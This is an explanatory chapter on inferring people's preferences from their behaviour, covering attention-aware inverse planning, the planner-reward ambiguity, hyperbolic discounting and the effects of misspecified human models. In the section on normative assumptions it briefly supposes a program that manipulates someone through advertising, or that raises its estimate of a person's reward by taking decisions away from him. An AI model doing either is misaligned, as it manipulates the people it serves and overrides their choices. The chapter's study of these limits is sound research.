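A driver can think many steps ahead and still plan badly if she overlooks a patch of ice. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model people who plan well but consider only the objects they notice. Like the Lunar Lander players, the driver misjudges what her actions will do, in her case because she left the ice out of her plan.

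In their model, a person tends to notice what matters for the task. Each set of objects she might notice has a score, which is the value her plan would really achieve if she considered only those objects, minus 1 for each object in the set. The model also adds a bias towards or against noticing certain kinds of object. Someone who learned to drive in a warm place, for example, might be biased against noticing ice. She picks a set by softmax with α = 1 and keeps it for the whole drive.

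How well an observer can estimate a bias depends on how much the object matters. Suppose that noticing a parked car directly ahead improves the plan by 50. After subtracting 1 for the effort of noticing it, the advantage is 49. A bias of −10 reduces this to 39 and a bias of −40 reduces it to 9. The driver almost always notices the car in either case, so an observer can't tell from her driving which bias she has. If noticing a patch of ice improves the plan by only 5, a bias of −10 turns an advantage of 4 into a disadvantage of 6. She now usually drives over the ice, so the observer can tell that she has a bias.

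Banerjee and colleagues found this pattern with 1,000 simulated drivers on a small grid. They estimated the drivers' biases about ice and traffic cones well, but biases about parked cars less accurately, because the penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that most drivers noticed them anyway.

They also tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice. The standard model assumed that she saw everything, but its settings for her noise, her discount rate and a bonus for driving on ice between cones could be adjusted. In 100 drives, she crossed two icy spots about equally often. Drives simulated from the best-fitting standard model mostly crossed only the first spot, were more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. In this case, no bonus for ice that the program could infer would reproduce her driving.

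For a more realistic test, the researchers used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The program inferred the biases of 215 simulated drivers, each of which noticed only one other vehicle at a time. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths. From about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver, the program could reliably recover the biases the researchers had given them. This shows that the calculation can work in complicated scenes, but not that real drivers choose what to notice in this way.

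The program was also given the utilities, so it inferred only what the drivers tended to overlook. If it also had to infer their preferences, a drive across the ice could mean either that the driver hadn't noticed the ice or that she was in a hurry. Banerjee and colleagues leave the joint inference of utilities and attention to future work.

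## What behaviour cannot reveal: the gym membership and other proofs

Watching the driver for longer might show whether she overlooked the ice or was in a hurry, but some questions about a person's goals remain unanswered however long we watch. A utility function is identifiable if unlimited observations would determine it, given the assumed model of the person.

Two mathematical results limit what an observer can learn about a person's goals from their behaviour. The first, from Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how the person plans. Skalse and Abate show that even an observer who knows exactly how the person plans and discounts the future may be unable to determine part of the utility function.

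### Any behaviour fits any goal

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", their word for a model of how the person turns any reward function into behaviour. They suppose the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching him for longer would add nothing. The observer then only has to split this behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

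For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour, if only one that ignores the reward. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no goal at all. Three of the possible splits are very simple. They describe the smoker from the first section like this:

- He plans perfectly, and his reward is 1 for whatever he actually does and 0 for anything else. He wants every cigarette he smokes, and on the days he doesn't smoke, he doesn't want one.
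- He has no reward and wants nothing. His planner would produce the same behaviour whatever he wanted.
- He always picks the action with the lowest reward, and his reward is −1 for whatever he actually does and 0 for anything else. He hates every cigarette and smokes it for that reason.

All three descriptions predict his behaviour perfectly. We can also apply the reversal in the last one to a sensible description. If a man wants to be healthy and plans fairly well, his behaviour would look the same if he wanted to be ill and planned, fairly well, to get the opposite of what he wants.

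A program that picks the wrong split can do a lot of harm. Suppose it has to choose between two actions on his behalf, each with a utility between −1 and 1. The wrong choice can leave him up to 2 worse off than the right one. If the program knows nothing about his utilities, its safest option is to toss a coin, and in the worst case he still loses 1 on average. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that whatever a program does without knowing the reward, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

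Preference inference also has milder ambiguities. Doubling all of someone's utilities doesn't change what is best for him, so it does no harm if a program can't tell the doubled utilities from the originals. Other ambiguities disappear when the observer sees a perfect planner in enough different environments. The ambiguity between planner and reward can remain, because someone who wants illness but pursues the opposite of what he wants would behave in every new environment like someone who wants health and pursues it.

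### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A typical simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length, so an explanation ten bits longer is about 1,000 times less likely.

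Suppose we had the shortest program that describes the smoker as a planner and a reward. Running the planner on the reward gives his behaviour, and a few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into any of the three empty descriptions. For example, the extra code can set the reward to 1 wherever the action matches what he does. Each empty description is therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest one.

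Describing what a person wants probably takes more information than describing his behaviour, because we also have to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong discuss an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, a bias known as anchoring. Suppose a man offers $20 for a bottle of wine after seeing a high number and $12 after seeing a low one. The two prices are enough to describe his behaviour, but to describe what he wants we also need to know what the wine is worth to him, perhaps $15, and how far each number moved his offer from that value. We need the same information for chocolate, where the bias seems to be stronger, and for everything else he might buy.

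*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), the longer version of the paper, considers other definitions of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the description of a man who wants nothing. With one extra assumption about the planner's input, it doesn't rule out the other two either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but someone could still meet that requirement by using one empty description in half of all situations and another in the rest.

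Armstrong said in a talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which would mean that every decision anyone has made was the best one possible.

### How far the argument holds

NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published its reviewers' objections to the draft. One reviewer wrote that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the result about arbitrary rewards, and that the paper's real contribution was the part about simplicity. That part relied on a strong assumption, that the intended description contains a lot of information beyond the behaviour. The reviewer found the authors' later explanation convincing and raised the score. The published paper still offers informal arguments for its conjecture that the intended description is much longer than the empty ones.

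Those arguments show that human biases are complicated, so the intended description must be long, but they don't show that the empty descriptions are shorter. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest way to describe it might be in terms of goals and biases. The intended description could then be the shortest, with the empty ones slightly longer.

Even so, simplicity would give us little reason to prefer the explanation that a man wants health and pursues it over the explanation that he wants illness and pursues the opposite. Code that searches for the highest reward is about as long as code that searches for the lowest, and 50 takes about as much space to write as −50. This part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture, and I think it is the stronger part.

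Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions can't come from observation. People often agree about what somebody else wants, although the same proof applies to human observers, so they must share some such assumptions.

The models in earlier sections also make such assumptions. Under softmax with a positive α, people choose better options more often than worse ones, which excludes anyone who seeks the worst. Evans and colleagues also assume that a person's errors come from missing knowledge, noise or hyperbolic discounting. Under these assumptions, a person's walk to lunch can count as evidence about their preferences.

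Observers do not always agree, though. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer. Goals inferred using an assumption that seems obvious to one group of observers may therefore reflect that group's own view of rationality.

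The assumptions matter even more if a program can influence the person it observes. Suppose it shows a man an advertisement and he buys the product. The advertisement may have told him about something he wanted or manipulated him into buying something he didn't want, and his purchase is consistent with both. The longer version of the paper points out that a program serving a man it models as irrational can increase his inferred reward by taking decisions away from him.

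### When accuracy is no guide

Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion, without a formal proof, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people want. He describes an "easy goal inference problem" in which the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

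Christiano's main reason is that we have no good way to check an answer. Researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of the smoker would also reproduce his smoking. To do better than he does, a program has to identify which of his actions to leave out, and it can't learn that by predicting him more accurately. Christiano doubts that a full account of human error would be any easier to write than a full account of human behaviour.

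A better science of the brain might not help either. Christiano suggests that the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success. That could explain behaviour compactly, but it isn't what people mean when they say what they want.

He accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. A program that infers whether a student likes Mexican food has a much easier task, because most observers would agree on what counts as a mistake.

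### The gym membership

Suppose now that the observer knows how the person plans, including her discount function. In Skalse and Abate's example, a person is deciding whether to join a gym. Joining gives a reward of −1. She can then exercise, which gives a reward of −16 and then 30 one step later, or go home, which gives 0. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so an outcome t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t).

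From the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1

Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −16 + 15 = −1

At first, joining and exercising is better than going home. After she has joined, going home is better. Skalse and Abate define three policies, or rules for choosing actions, that she might follow:

- A **resolute** person keeps to the preferences she had at the start. She joins and exercises.
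- A **naive** person, like Alice, expects to keep to her plan. She joins, then goes home.
- A **sophisticated** person, like Beth, knows she wouldn't exercise, so she doesn't join.

Moghimi and colleagues' programs are resolute in this sense. To predict a resolute person's choice, an observer has to know when she made her plan. Suppose she can have 2 now or 3 one step later. If she has just started planning, she takes the 2, because the delayed 3 is worth only 1.5 to her. If she made her plan two steps ago, she valued the 2 at 2/3 and the 3 at 3/4, so she waits. A naive or sophisticated person makes the same choice in both cases.

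A sophisticated person is difficult to predict for a different reason. With k = 1, she is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later, but one step earlier she valued them at 0.5 and 0.67. Her earlier decision therefore depends on how she will break the tie. Skalse and Abate assume that she picks each tied option equally often, which makes her expected utilities unique.

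They prove that all three policies exist in any episodic environment, here meaning one that always ends within a fixed number of steps. The proofs need a limit like this because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so a hyperbolic discounter would give infinite value to an endless series of small rewards. If she discounts exponentially, all three policies match the ordinary optimal policy.

### Same choices, different best plan

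In the smallest example, a woman makes one decision, whether to take one thing today or another tomorrow. With k = 1, she halves the value of tomorrow's option. The table gives two possible utility functions.

| | Today's option | Tomorrow's option | Value to her now | Better without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First utility function | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | Today's |
| Second utility function | 4 | 6 | 4 and 3 | Tomorrow's |

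Under both utility functions, today's option is worth 1 more to her when she chooses, so with α = 1 she takes it 73% of the time. Even an observer who knows α and k exactly and watches her make this choice a million times can't tell which function is hers. She may have no use for tomorrow's option, or she may be too impatient to wait for it even though she would do better to.

The proof uses the fact that softmax probabilities stay the same if and only if the expected utility of every option in a situation changes by the same amount. The second function gives today's option 3 more utility than the first does, and tomorrow's option 6 more. She halves the 6, so her expected utility for each option rises by 3.

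In general, we can add x to the immediate option and x/d(t) to one that comes t steps later, where d(t) is her weight for that delay. She multiplies the second amount by d(t), so both options gain x for her. For someone who uses a different weight, D(t), the later option gains x × D(t)/d(t) instead, so the two gains are no longer equal. Since x can be any positive or negative number, we can make the difference large enough to reverse that person's choice.

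Skalse and Abate generalise this in two results. If two discount functions differ at any delay that can occur, there is an episodic environment in which the behaviour of a person with one of them doesn't determine what a person with the other would do. If the functions differ at a delay of one step, this is true in every episodic environment except those in which no action affects which state comes next, apart from the end of the episode. In both results, whatever the person's true utility function is, a different one fits their behaviour equally well.

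No exponential rate matches a hyperbolic curve at every delay, which is a problem for a program meant to advise a hyperbolic discounter by the standards of an exponential one. With k = 1, the exponential rate δ = 0.5 gives the same weight as the hyperbolic curve after one step, but after two steps the hyperbolic weight is 1/3 and the exponential weight is 1/4. The results also cover people who look only a fixed number of steps ahead. If someone looks only three steps ahead, her present choice is the same whether a meal four steps away is worth 20 or −20.

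Skalse and Abate also describe exactly what behaviour can't reveal about naive and sophisticated people. Behaviour determines how much better one action is than another in the same state, but leaves one free number for each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the corresponding result for exponential discounting, where the same freedom exists but doesn't change which plan is best at the person's own discount rate. Under hyperbolic discounting, the freedom is harmful because the observer usually wants to judge the plan by some other standard. Skalse and Abate leave the exact description open for resolute people, because a resolute person's behaviour can depend on the time while their utilities can't.

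Their definitions differ slightly from the model of Alice and Beth, in which people also expect their own later choices to be noisy. The one-decision example works in either model because it involves no later choice.

### Another reason to join a gym

The gym membership shows the same problem over several steps. Suppose the woman is naive, and compare the original utilities with a different set:

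| | Wants to be fit | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit | 30 | 0 |
| Best plan without discounting | Join and exercise | Join and go home |

In the second column, she enjoys having joined, finds exercise slightly unpleasant and gets nothing from it. Under either set, joining is worth 1 more to her than going home, and once she has joined, exercising is worth 1 less than going home. With α = 1, she therefore joins 73% of the time and, once she has joined, exercises 27% of the time, whichever set is hers. A program that encourages her to exercise would help her if she has the first set and annoy her if she has the second.

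Economists often get a single answer by fixing the utility of one option in each state at zero. Here, going home gets zero both before and after joining, and so does the later benefit, since enjoying it is her only option in that state. The remaining utilities must then be 1 for joining and −1 for exercising. This answer is wrong for a woman who wants to be fit.

If she is sophisticated, the observer can rule out this rival. A sophisticated woman who wanted to be fit would expect to waste the membership, so joining would be worth −1 to her and she would join only 27% of the time. But other utilities would still fit her behaviour, such as −1 for joining, −1 for exercising and no benefit.

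### What other evidence can settle

The observer can separate the two explanations by watching her in a second environment. Suppose the gym sells a membership that includes a session she can't cancel. If she wants to be fit, this membership is worth 1 to her in advance, and she buys it 73% of the time. If she only likes being a member, it is worth 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, and she buys it 62% of the time. The difference is small, so he would need to see a few hundred such choices to be fairly sure. He also has to assume that the commitment itself doesn't bother her.

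This works for the same reason as economists' exclusion restrictions, which change one part of the decision and leave the rest alone. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), a program does this deliberately by changing the environment of the agent it observes. The program is designed to learn only as much of the reward as it needs for its own decisions. An observer of one person and one gym may not have many environments to choose from.

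Observing the woman in new environments helps with the problem in Skalse and Abate's result, because the observer knows how she plans. It doesn't help by itself with Mindermann and Armstrong's, because without restrictions on how she might plan, the observer can fit her behaviour by assuming she plans differently in each environment.

People can also say what they believe. A poker example in the longer version of Mindermann and Armstrong's paper shows how much this can matter. Alice has three kings and two tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. She calls, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, instead of folding and giving up the money. She may want to win and be relying on the odds, which are against Bob having the tens. Or she may have concluded from his confidence that he has them, and want him to win because she hopes to seduce him. Her call is consistent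 with either of these reward functions, although they are exact opposites.

If Alice says beforehand that Bob is probably bluffing, the call suggests that she wants the money. But the observer has to assume she is telling the truth and acting on what she says. Christiano's version of the problem already counts answers to questions as behaviour, and someone who pursues the opposite of what she wants could give the same answers.

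Statements do help under a modest assumption about honesty, such as that people describe their own preferences correctly four times out of five. When the smoker says he wants to quit, the odds that this is true rise by a factor of 4. If he says it on ten occasions and we treat each as new evidence, they rise by a factor of about a million. But he may say it every time because his family expects it, and then counting each statement as new evidence would repeat the mistake the program made with his cigarettes.

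The observer can also rely on a strong prior. In the example with one decision, suppose he has watched long enough to know that today's option is worth exactly 1 more to the woman now. If his prior is uniform over values from 0 to 10 for both utilities, the probability that waiting is better for her is 0.8. If the range is −10 to 10, the probability is 0.4. More observations of the same choice won't bring these answers closer together.

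A prior based on evidence can do better. If most people who join gyms say a year later that they wish they had exercised more, the observer has good reason to favour the first explanation of the membership. But he is then judging this woman by what other people say about themselves, and will be wrong about her if she is unusual.

### What this means for the food truck and the donut shop

The inferred ranking of the food trucks depends less on priors than on the model of how the student plans. If he walks to get food he likes and prefers shorter walks, his route implies that he likes Mexican food most and Lebanese food least. This holds for any prior that allows all three trucks a reasonable range of values, unless he made a very unlikely mistake.

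The observer can be less certain about how strongly the student expected to find the Mexican truck. In the simplified version, if the observer allows the truck to be worth up to 100 to the student, the student must have put the probability of finding it above 0.4. If the observer allows values up to 200, any probability above 0.13 is enough. The conclusion about the student's belief therefore depends on the limit chosen for the utilities. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this kind of uncertainty about an agent's model of the world, and examines what the agent might do in a new situation given all the models that fit its behaviour.

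The conclusion that a naive Alice prefers the cafe depends much more on priors. The earlier calculations assumed that the cafe is less pleasant on arrival and better afterwards. The table adds the opposite pattern, again with k = 1 and no noise. "At the start" refers to the comparison between the cafe and the nearer donut shop, and "at the door" refers to the door of the donut shop where she gives in.

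| | On arrival | One step later | Total | Value at the start | Value at the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donuts | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0.83 | 5.00 |
| Cafe, as before | −10 | 20 | 10 | 1.19 | 1.67 |
| Cafe, other version | 50 | −51 | −1 | 1.05 | 3.92 |

In both versions, Alice sets out for the cafe and then gives in to the donuts. In the second version, the cafe is slightly worse for her overall than the donuts, so giving in does her no harm. That version requires a vegetarian meal to bring enormous pleasure and then enormous regret, which few people would believe. But a uniform prior over a wide enough range of values gives it the same probability as the first, and observing her walk doesn't change that. The prior therefore needs to include some information about donuts and vegetables.

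Changing the priors also changed the 0.59 figure for the three lunches and how temptation ranked against false belief for a single walk.

Whatever utilities we assign to Alice, her preference must have changed on the way if she knew about both donut shops, considered them identical and wasn't careless. But we can't infer from her walk which of the two preferences a program should help her follow.

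## What a wrong model of the person costs, and whether it can be learned

The proofs about the gym membership assumed that the observer knows how the woman plans. In practice he has to guess, and his guess will leave something out. Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed model of a person and the way that person really chooses.

### Ninety-nine boring days

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. Suppose she is a student revising for an exam. A program that models her as enjoying revision will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A program that includes the exam as her goal could predict all 100, but only if it also models the rest of her plan correctly. If it predicts two days off that she doesn't take, it is right on only 98 days. A researcher who chooses the more accurate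 program will then choose the one that is wrong about what she wants.

More data of the same kind makes this worse. Suppose the first program gives each of its daily predictions a probability of 0.99, and the second gives each of its own 0.98. The student's 100 days are then about 67 times as likely under the first program, and each additional student who behaves the same way multiplies the odds by another 67. Bayes' rule favours whichever available hypothesis best predicts the record, and when none of them is exactly right, that hypothesis may have the wrong utilities.

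The mistake matters once circumstances change. If the student could pass with a week's work, the first program would still predict 99 days of revision. Steinhardt and Evans accept that a closer look at how she revises might reveal the exam, but they point out that a model closer to the real mechanism doesn't always predict better. Linguists think sentences have a tree structure, yet the language models that best predicted the next word treated text as a plain sequence. One remedy they suggest is to concentrate on the predictions most closely tied to the goal, which here would be what she does on day 100.

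The available records often leave out that day. Websites hold short records of many people, and even a long record of one student's browsing would probably show her course notes but not her exam. A program can also misjudge what a person knew or could have done. If it thinks a man could have taken a lift that was out of order, it may infer that he likes stairs. If it assumes he remembers his password when he keeps forgetting it, it may infer that he likes resetting it.

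Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a case much like the broken promise to help a friend. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days of waiting, a softmax version of the program assigned a very high probability to the task not being worth the effort to her. A version that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned this a high probability. When Alice did the task, the softmax version attributed her behavior on all nine days to noise, and its estimate returned almost to where it had started.

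Even observing a smoker in new circumstances might not expose the error of inferring that he values smoking. In the post, Bob would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the risks or expects to relapse. Because of what they know about addiction, people doubt that he values smoking, but Steinhardt and Evans think this knowledge is hard to write down as a formal assumption.

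### One equation, eight biases

To measure the cost of a wrong model, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with known biases in *Human irrationality*. They started from the Bellman equation, which describes a perfect planner:

V(s) = maximum over a of the average of [U(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of being in state s, γ discounts the future, and the average is over the possible next states s′. The researchers changed one part of the equation at a time.

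| Part of the equation | Biases from changing it |
|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Softmax noise |
| Probabilities of the next states | Illusion of control; optimism or pessimism |
| Utility | Losses count for more than gains, and large amounts feel less than proportionately large |
| Sum of present and future | Judging an experience by its best moment |
| Discounting | A lower γ; looking only a few steps ahead; hyperbolic discounting |

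They used simulations because nobody can assign a bias to a real person or look up his true utilities.

The main test used 20 small random environments with ten states and two actions each. The program was given up to 30 observed actions and assigned a probability to each of 64 possible utility functions. Its score was the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true one, so lower is better. A program that had no observations and assigned all 64 equal probability would score 4.16.

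Assuming softmax with α = 10 when the person had a different bias could produce a worse score than ignoring the behaviour and using the prior. A program that uses only the prior spreads its probability over all the possibilities, but one with a wrong model of the person may put nearly all of it on the wrong ones. If the second program gives the true function a probability of 0.001, it scores 6.9.

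The model of the bias didn't have to be exact. In many cases, a program that modeled the right type of bias at the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed softmax. The same was true of a program that modeled one kind of short-sightedness as another, where the two kinds were steep discounting and a limit on the number of steps.

### What a short-sighted man reveals

One of their small grids shows how a bias can make behaviour more informative. A man can walk to a distant reward worth 4 or a nearer one worth either 1 or 0. If he plans perfectly, he walks to the distant reward in both cases, so an observer can't tell what the nearer one is worth. If he looks only five steps ahead, he goes to the nearer reward when it is worth 1 but not when it is worth 0, so an observer who knows about this limit can tell the two cases apart.

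An observer who assumes the man chooses by softmax would misread the same walk. A softmax chooser would be likely to settle for the nearer reward only if it were worth almost as much as the distant one, so the observer would infer that the nearer reward's value is well above 1.

Chan and colleagues found the same advantage with simulated drivers merging into a lane between two cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they valued speed. Those who planned three or five steps ahead drove off the road to overtake the front car if they valued speed enough. The program estimated which of four possible weights a driver gave to speed. After watching a seven-step driver, it typically gave the true weight a probability of 0.25, no better than guessing. For a three-step driver, this rose to 0.50.

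In the random environments, every bias except the one that distorts gains and losses had at least one strength at which people revealed more about their goals than perfect planners did, given enough data. But the researchers compared the best strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference harder. The best setting for "illusion of control" was its opposite, a person who treats the possible results of an action as almost equally likely. The researchers also gave the program each person's exact bias. And a short planning horizon still hides how much a person values anything beyond it.

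*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives another example, in which a person chooses between two actions that lead to an apple or a banana. If each action gives either fruit half the time, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so his choices don't reveal which fruit he likes. Someone still learning the odds who gets an apple from the first action will tend to repeat it if he likes apples and switch if he prefers bananas. An observer who sees the fruit can therefore infer his taste from whether he repeats the action or switches.

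But the observer has to know that the person is learning. In a simulated grid with 25 possible utility functions, a program that treated a learner's behaviour as fixed gave the true function a probability only slightly above 4% after 181 attempts, about the same as guessing. A program that allowed for learning but had the details wrong did well in most cases. The earliest attempts were the most misleading, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record their demonstrations.

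### When a small error stays small

The models in these tests were often badly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct model can also cause large errors in the inferred utilities. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the assumed and true choice probabilities, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ. They measure the error in the utilities by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

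Their first theorem covers actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any record of behaviour, there is a possible true model that is as close to the assumed one as we like and makes the recorded actions the person's most likely ones. Even so, the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

An example adapted from theirs shows how this can happen. A man can set a dimmer switch anywhere between 0 and 1. He likes dim light, but an odd attraction to settings within a tiny band around 1 makes him a billion times as likely to choose them as he otherwise would be. If the band is a trillionth wide, he still chooses a setting in it less than once in a thousand times, so softmax describes his choices almost perfectly. But if the record contains a single choice and it happens to be 1, the program will infer that he likes bright light.

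Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the recorded choices. Their second theorem excludes them with a condition called strong log-concavity. Take the logarithm of an action's probability and plot it against an unknown number in the utility function. The curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, under both the true model and the assumed one. So if raising the number has started to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Under this condition,

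average squared error in the utilities ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model

The first average covers the records the person might have produced, and the second covers the situations he actually meets. Halving the model's error halves the upper bound on the damage.

Some simple problems violate the condition. In one of the paper's examples, going up leads towards two rewards worth θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the probability of going up falls and then rises as θ increases.

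Even when the condition holds, c may be very small. One example is a softmax choice between two options with α = 1, where the unknown number is the difference in their utilities. If the difference is at most 2, c is 0.105 and the model error is multiplied by 19. If the difference can be as large as 5, c is 0.0066 and the multiplier is about 300. The limit still shrinks in proportion to the model error, but it is of little use when the model is noticeably wrong.

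The same is true of their result for a wrong discount rate. The model error is at most proportional to the gap between the assumed rate and the true one. With four actions, utilities between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the formula gives a limit of 40. A softmax model that gives the smoker a 27% chance of smoking, when he smokes on 90% of days, has an error of only 0.89.

The errors in their experiments were much smaller than these limits allow. In simulated grids and versions of the Lunar Lander game, the error in the inferred utilities rose gradually as the bias got stronger. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who failed to allow properly for gravity. They trained a program to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true model of a human player. To create models of varying accuracy, they mixed this program in different proportions with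 a near-perfect pilot. Inferences about where the player wanted to land became more accurate as the mixture became more human, and the researchers found no sign that a small error in the model led to a large error in the inferred goal.

This is modest evidence about real people. The program had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and every improvement moved the model directly towards the right answer. Researchers who don't know the right answer may correct only one of two mistakes that had been cancelling each other out.

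### Which mistakes the common models tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) instead assumes unlimited data and identifies which mistakes are harmless. The observer knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each state, and finds utilities that reproduce this behaviour under his assumed model. The table shows when those utilities are guaranteed to be good enough. The third model, maximum causal entropy, describes a person who maximises utility plus a bonus for keeping her choices random.

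| Assumed model | Utilities give the right best plan | Utilities rank all plans correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | Only if the model is exactly right and the person uses every optimal action | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Softmax | If she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | If she follows softmax with any α |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition known | If she follows the model with any weight on randomness |

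The observer therefore doesn't need to know α to rank plans correctly, because doubling α has the same effect on choices as doubling every utility. If he only needs to find the best plan, softmax also works for people whose noise has quite a different shape, as long as their most frequent action is their best one. The smoker doesn't meet this condition, because his most frequent action isn't his best.

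None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong transition rule, such as the Lunar Lander players' mistaken physics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a small error in either can make the inferred utilities badly wrong. Skalse and Abate had supposed in 2022 that a small error would leave them roughly right.

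They measure the distance between utility functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all plans the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If the assumed discount rate differs from the true one at all, no method can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they consider very large. The theorem applies when actions affect what happens next and any utility function is possible. It also requires the model's predictions to stay the same under a certain change to the utilities that doesn't affect how plans rank at the assumed discount rate. All three models in the table meet this requirement, and a similar theorem covers the transition rule.

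A single decision shows why. A man can take something worth 181 to him today or something worth 200 tomorrow. He multiplies the value of anything a day away by 0.90, so tomorrow's option is worth 180 to him now and he prefers today's by 1. The program can infer this difference from his choices, but it assumes he multiplies by 0.91. Under that assumption, each pair of utilities in the table fits his behaviour perfectly.

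| Inferred value of today's option | Inferred value of tomorrow's option | Advantage of today's at 0.91 | Advantage of today's at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 183 | 200 | 1 | 3 |
| −181 | −200 | 1 | −1 |

If the program settles on the last pair and then uses the man's real discount rate to advise him, it will wrongly recommend waiting. If it had assumed a weight of 0.90 from the start, today's option would have come out ahead by 1 under every pair that fitted his choices. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.11 could also produce the weight of 0.90, so a slightly wrong k can lead to the same bad advice here. The 2024 paper leaves the general case of hyperbolic discounting open.

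This example also explains why Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. Suppose tomorrow's option is already known to be worth 200. Then only the second pair fits, and the estimate for today's option is wrong by 2. If the program had used 0.92, the estimate would be wrong by 4, so the error in the estimate grows in proportion to the error in the assumption. Hong and colleagues assume that only one utility function fits best, and Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by squared distance, because doubling all of a person's utilities produces a large distance without changing any choice, while very small utilities are close to their own negatives, which reverse every choice.

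Skalse and Abate's result describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how often a program would settle on something like the last pair. A program given that both utilities are positive would never do so. They accept that restricting the possible utility functions may restore a guarantee, provided the true one is still among them. The wrong choice is also worth only 1 less to the man than the right one, when both are worth about 180. Their distance measure rescales utilities, so it counts this reversal as heavily as one where he would lose much more.

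Another theorem in the paper covers small errors of any kind in the predicted choices. Suppose a man values the train 0.01 more than the bus. With α = 1, he takes the train on 50.25% of days, so a model that is wrong by half a percentage point can reverse his inferred preference. The reversal hardly matters if he is almost indifferent. But a man whose choices are much noisier, with α = 0.01, would take the train just as often if he valued it 1 more than the bus, so the same error can reverse a much larger preference. Skalse and Abate prove that any model whose choice probabilities vary continuously with the utilities has this weakness, unless something else limits which utilities are possible.

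### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

No model written by hand will be exactly right, so a program could try to learn a person's biases along with their utilities. Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). According to Hong and colleagues, the method learns general biases from demonstrations of similar tasks. It replaces the exact planning equation with a deep-learning model, so researchers don't have to alter the equation by hand for each bias.

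However, a program free to learn any planner can match the behaviour to any goal, as the proof about planners and rewards showed, so it needs some further assumption. One option is to include tasks with known goals. If researchers tell a man which exit of a maze has the highest reward and he repeatedly takes the nearest one instead, the program can learn that he is short-sighted. It can then use this to infer his goal in mazes where it is unknown.

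This works only if he plans the same way in both kinds of task. Cheung and colleagues found that people's time preferences for food and money are only moderately correlated, which gives some reason to doubt that he does. A program that learned a man's impatience from a game played for money might misjudge how tempting he finds a donut.

The program could instead assume that he plans almost perfectly, with only as much error as is needed to explain his behaviour. It would then not need tasks with known goals, but it would have little protection against consistent errors in one direction, such as the smoker's.

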